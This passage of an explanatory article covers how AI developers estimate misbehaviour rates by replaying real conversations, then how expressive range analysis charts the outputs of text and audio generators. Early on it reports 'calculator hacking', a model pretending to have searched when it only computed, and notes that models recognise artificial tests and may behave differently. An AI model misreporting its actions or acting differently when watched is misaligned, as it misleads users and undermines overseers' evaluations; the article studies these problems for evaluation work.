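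| Kind of misbehaviour | Failures on challenging prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | not tested | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The challenging prompts are useful for finding serious failures, but they are a poor guide to how often those failures will happen in use. GPT-5.4 failed on them about three times as often for violence as for hate, but in real traffic hate failures were about three times as common as violence failures. It passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, yet still failed in that category about 11 times per 100,000 replies in use.

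Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as replaying conversations. But replaying gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. OpenAI revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

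The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that, without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less than the researchers had expected, although they warn that this may not hold when a model gains major new abilities.

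Using real conversations also avoids the problem that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

The forecasts and the actual rates come from the same automated grader, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000, that would add 10 per 100,000 to both figures, nearly as much as the rate for violence. The traffic also leaves out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, where the rates may differ.

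OpenAI has since made such estimates part of its release process. It estimated rates of disallowed content on traffic resembling real use for GPT-5.4, and did so again in the system card for GPT-5.5, which reports that model's safety tests.

Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

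Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures if the sample is too small. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about every ten days in a service with a million conversations a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling again.

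### Failures that nobody has defined

Every estimate so far requires a definition of the failure, because a judge can't count something it hasn't been told to look for. Calculator hacking wasn't on OpenAI's list of failures when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on replayed conversations from before that release, and report that it would have revealed the problem in time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search.

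They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without the search finding it. With about 700,000 replies, and assuming the search finds anything that occurs at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. At a million replies a day, a misbehaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 29 times daily. The limit for a known failure that never appears in the same sample is much lower, about 0.4 per 100,000, because an evaluator who knows what to look for needs only one example to detect it.

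The assumption that the search detects anything occurring ten times may also be too optimistic, because ten deceptive replies that look normal could easily go unnoticed among 700,000. If a new tool makes a new kind of failure possible, old conversations may contain no request that would trigger it, however many the developer replays.

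## Charting a language model the way game generators are charted

Expressive range analysis can reveal a failure that nobody has defined, as it did with Launchpad's bias towards straight levels. The method works fairly well for a language model answering one prompt or a narrow range of prompts, but it works badly for a general-purpose model as a whole, because nobody can list everything people might ask and few properties mean the same thing for a poem, a recipe and a legal letter.

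Boucher, Smith and Telliel (2024), in *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, proposed using the method, which Smith co-invented, on generative AI. The paper classifies analyses in five ways:

- **Quantitative or qualitative.** Most analyses use numbers, but an evaluator could interview players and chart the themes that come up.
- **Product or process.** An evaluator can study the outputs, or the work of getting them, such as how many attempts a user needs.
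- **Objective or subjective.** Linearity follows from a level's geometry, while leniency depends on someone's intuition about which obstacles are harsh.
- **Semantic or content-agnostic.** A semantic measure describes what is in the outputs. A content-agnostic one might record only how much they differ.
- **Automated or manual.** A program can score thousands of outputs, but a person may notice things that are hard to program.

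The original study of Launchpad was quantitative, semantic and automated, and it covered only the product. Boucher and colleagues suggest trying the neglected approaches, especially qualitative and manual analysis.

The paper also describes two difficulties. The first is choosing prompts. Launchpad starts from random numbers and always makes a platform level, but a chatbot needs a request in words, and random words would mostly produce useless replies. The second is finding metrics that are meaningful for such varied outputs and practical to apply to thousands of them. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves running the analysis on real AI systems to future work.

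### Charting thunder

The closest later test used sound. In *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025) dealt with the first difficulty by treating a model with one fixed prompt as a separate generator. They gave two models the prompt "thunder", listened to a few clips and noticed that the thunderclaps differed in timing and prominence. So they plotted 100 clips from each model by the timing of the loudest moment and its loudness relative to the rest of the clip. Stable Audio Open usually produced a distinct thunderclap in the first two seconds. MMAudio rarely produced a distinct one at all, and it added the sound of rain.

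Morse and colleagues generated 15,000 clips, with each of three models producing 100 clips for each of 50 everyday sounds. They tried the thunder axes on five of the sounds, but the axes were informative only for helicopters, which tended to fly past in Stable Audio Open's clips. To compare all 50 sounds, they switched to general measurements of pitch, loudness and timbre, and combined each group into two axes by principal component analysis. Those charts showed differences, such as MMAudio's rain clips clustering tightly, but the axes have no direct interpretation.

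To work for text, such a chart needs a defined range of prompts, axes that would show the failure, enough samples, and a reference chart for comparison.

### A defined range of prompts

A game generator's design limits what it can produce, and a developer can restrict a language model similarly. In *Generate Diverse Skills with Large Language Models*, Xu and Verbrugge (2026) built a game in which players arrange elements such as fire and water on a five-by-five grid, and a model turns the arrangement into a combat skill. They tested it on 105 arrangements and required every skill to use a fixed vocabulary of 11 actions and 11 modifiers, so anyone charting the skills would know what range the chart covers.

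With a general-purpose model, the evaluator has to choose the prompts, and the choice can change the result as much as the choice of model does. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and drew 100 responses to each wording from each model, 12,000 in all. Then they calculated how much of the variation in two scores came from each source:

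| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Which prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeating one prompt on one model | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Each response was a list of about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score was the average over the list. Two lists with no idea in common could therefore score the same, so the 10.6% doesn't mean that a model keeps repeating its ideas. The percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers wrote, since ten nearly identical wordings would have made the prompt look unimportant.

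One of the ten prompts told the models not to use titles or colons. This was meant to change only the layout, but the models repeated the same phrasings, with over 100 exact duplicates of some common ideas, and the share of unique ideas was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt. Surendran and Cooper (2026), in *Fill-in-the-Blank Microgames*, saw something similar when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 96 tiny games. Surendran judged 75% of the games from short prompts to be distinct, compared with 60% of those from long, detailed ones. Surendran was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced each game. Still, adding formatting rules to make answers easier to score may narrow the distribution that the chart is supposed to describe.

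### Axes on which the failure shows

Researchers can chart some story generators much as they chart platform levels. In *Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative*, Kybartas, Verbrugge and Lessard (2020) adapted expressive range analysis to stories that emerge from simulated characters. They couldn't say what makes such a story good, so they charted conflict instead. Their system stores each character's goals as a list of desired values for facts about the world, which a program can compare.

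Someone has to judge where a language model's stories fall on each axis. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) took eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as stylised or natural and changing or static, and used a language model to classify the main characters of 4,400 machine-written stories on each pair. These are good named axes because a reader can understand what a shift along them means. But when experts labelled 100 stories to test the method, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight two-way choices also make 256 combinations, so 4,400 stories would average only about 17 per cell.

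Names are much easier to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied language models' tendency to name characters Elara or Elias. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages, extracted 88,919 fictional characters and calculated the collision probability, the chance that two named characters from the same model share a name. They split this probability into collisions on names that each model already overused and collisions on other names.

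With ordinary prompts, the collision probability averaged 7.3%, the same as picking at random from about 14 equally common names. The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Collisions on those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, so a chart that tracked only them would have made the problem look almost solved. But collisions on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, started calling characters Hemlock.

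Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that such lists displace the repetition instead of removing it. In their own averages, though, total collisions fell by more than three quarters, to about 1.6%. The drawback was that in English, the share of characters with a name found in official records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models used more invented names.

A better remedy was to have the model write each story with placeholders for the names and then propose five sets of names. A program chose from these, avoiding names already common in that model's output. The strictest version cut the collision probability to 0.4%.

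The researchers could design this test because people had already noticed Elara. When nobody has noticed a failure, the evaluator has to hope that it shows up on axes chosen for other reasons.

### Enough samples

Launchpad's developers could make 10,000 levels cheaply. Answers from a large language model are more expensive to generate and judge, which tempts researchers to use small samples. Xu and Verbrugge sampled five skills for each arrangement. If the model produces a kind of skill 5% of the time for some arrangement, five samples will miss it 77% of the time.

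The number of samples needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Prompt Wrangling*, Moradi Karkaj, Nelson and colleagues (2024) reran a competition in which entrants wrote prompts to get ChatGPT to build letter-shaped levels out of blocks. The 15 prompts ranked the same with 10 levels per letter as with 100. But the ranking used average scores, which stabilize with far fewer samples than the edges of a distribution do.

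Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 responses per prompt to show the width of the distribution and the chance of an exceptional response (one in the top 1%). Fifty is reasonable for the width but too few for the top 1%, because a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing even one such response. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 responses.

### A reference chart

A game developer can compare a generator's chart with one from before the latest change, or with levels that people designed. Anyone with two versions of a language model can make the first comparison too. It's harder for outsiders who use a commercial service, because the company may change the model without notice, leaving them with a chart of a model that no longer exists. When Moradi Karkaj and colleagues repeated the competition about six months later, one prompt rose from 14th place to 3rd and another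 from 9th to 4th, and the researchers could only partly determine why.

Human references are scarce. Brei and colleagues collected 200 recent stories from an online forum, had a model work out a writing prompt that would fit each one, and gave those prompts to the models. The human and model stories are well matched by subject, but each prompt has only one human story. The collection can therefore show how the characters people write vary across many prompts, but not how differently two people would respond to the same prompt.

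A reference can also describe the wrong thing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared names in the stories with birth records and found that Leo made up 16.6% of the names in French stories but 0.7% of French births. That is clearly excessive, but novelists don't choose characters' names in proportion to births. The researchers acknowledge that their strictest method probably repeats names less than human fiction does, which would be over-dispersion, and that they don't know the right rate.

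### A hypothetical chart of advice

Suppose a developer wants to know how fine-tuning changed the advice a model gives. The developer writes 200 questions, such as whether to accept a job in another city, and draws 50 answers to each from the model before fine-tuning and 50 after, 20,000 in all. A judge rates how firmly each answer takes a side, from 0 to 10, and counts the options it offers. These two numbers are the axes of the chart. The results below are invented.

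| Kind of answer | Firmness | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm recommendation | 7–10 | 1 | 35% | 5% |
| Mild preference | 4–6 | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| Even-handed list | 0–3 | 3 or more | 25% | 84% |
| Vague reply | 0–3 | 0 | 10% | 1% |

The first chart would have four patches of similar brightness. The second would have one bright patch and some faint traces, and the effective number of kinds of answer would have fallen from 3.5 to 1.4. The developer would also see that firm advice and vague replies had both nearly disappeared. Losing the vague replies is an improvement, and losing the firm advice matters less if users can still get it by asking, though the chart doesn't show whether they can.

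This chart pools all 200 questions, and pooling can hide a complete collapse. Suppose that before fine-tuning, every question gets a firm answer (firmness 8) half the time and an even-handed one (firmness 2) the other half. Afterwards, 100 of the questions always get the firm answer and the other 100 always get the even-handed one. The two pooled charts are identical, although the model now treats each question the same way every time. The variance of firmness reveals the change once the developer splits it up:

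total variance = average variance within a question + variance of the questions' averages.

The total is 9 in both cases, but it is 9 + 0 before fine-tuning and 0 + 9 after.

The developer could draw a separate chart for each question, but with only 50 answers per question, each chart would be sparse. Suppose every question has some kind of answer with a 5% share, and fine-tuning doesn't affect it. For about 14 of the 200 questions, that kind of answer would appear in the first sample and be missing from the second by chance alone. So a few newly empty cells wouldn't be evidence that the model had lost those kinds of answers.

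The axes can also miss a change in the answers to a single question. If the model used to recommend taking the job half the time and staying the other half, and now always recommends staying, the chart doesn't change, because each answer is still firm and still offers one option. To detect this change, the developer would need to record which option each answer favours, and the possible options differ from question to question.

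A rare harmful answer would almost certainly be missing from the sample. If one in every million of the fine-tuned model's answers to these questions is harmful, its 10,000 answers have a 1% chance of including one. Even if one turned up, readers might not notice it on the chart, because firm advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine would land in the same cell as firm advice to see a doctor.

### Named axes and embeddings

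Instead of choosing axes, the developer could track the average embedding distance between answers. But if that distance fell by a fifth, they wouldn't know whether the model had stopped giving firm advice or had started opening every answer with the same sentence.

In the study of character names, the two approaches gave very different impressions of the same stories. Under a milder version of the remedy, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 0.5%, but the average embedding similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. Someone who looked only at the embeddings could easily have missed the change in names. But the embeddings don't support concluding from the names alone that the stories became much more varied.

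Most of the stories had to include five things, given as pictures or as a list of words. Stories without this requirement were more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.312 instead of 0.271. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that this happened however the characters got their names. The figures don't distinguish between similarity in plot, setting and phrasing.

General measurements can also overstate a model's variety by counting its mistakes. Morse and colleagues point out that a model would appear to have a wider range if it sometimes produced other noises when asked for a dog. Checking even a simple named property, such as whether the clip contains a dog, would expose this.

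Combining several general measurements into one score makes the result harder still to interpret. Morse and colleagues compared the variance of each model's clips with that of 2,000 real recordings, setting the real value at 1:

| Model | Loudness | Pitch | Timbre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio Open | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| MMAudio | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

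Stable Audio Open varies pitch too much and loudness and timbre too little. These errors offset each other, so its average looks almost exactly right. The figures also pool all 50 sounds, so they don't show how much a model varies its clips of any one sound.

The developer in the advice example could use embeddings to find the questions whose answers changed most, read those answers, and define a named property for whatever seems to have changed. Morse and colleagues similarly recommend that sound designers listen to clips before choosing axes. The developer should then measure the new property on fresh answers, because some of the largest changes in the first sample will be due only to chance.
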